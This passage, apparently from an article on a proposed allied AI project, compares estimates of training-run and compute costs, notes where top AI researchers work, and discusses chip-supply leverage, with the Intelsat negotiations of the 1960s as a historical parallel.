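Abecassis and colleagues' estimates look more affordable, at about $7 billion for a leading training run in 2028 and $21 billion for the computers. These cover one run and one set of machines, while Leicht also counts experiments, salaries and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and existing industries. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who now work for American companies, whom a new project would have to persuade to return.

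The project would also need American chips. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines and other supplies if Washington blocks chip sales. The threat would be stronger with Japan and South Korea, but Leicht doubts that either would join reliably, because both depend on American protection. Leicht thinks the project is unlikely to happen.

Allies can get better terms from an American offer if they have an alternative, even a doubtful one. Belfield thinks the allies' chip industries, researchers and energy give them some leverage to demand a proper place. European governments had less to bargain with in the 1960s. They considered threatening to build their own satellite network, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get in Intelsat. By the 1980s they had a regional system that competed with it.
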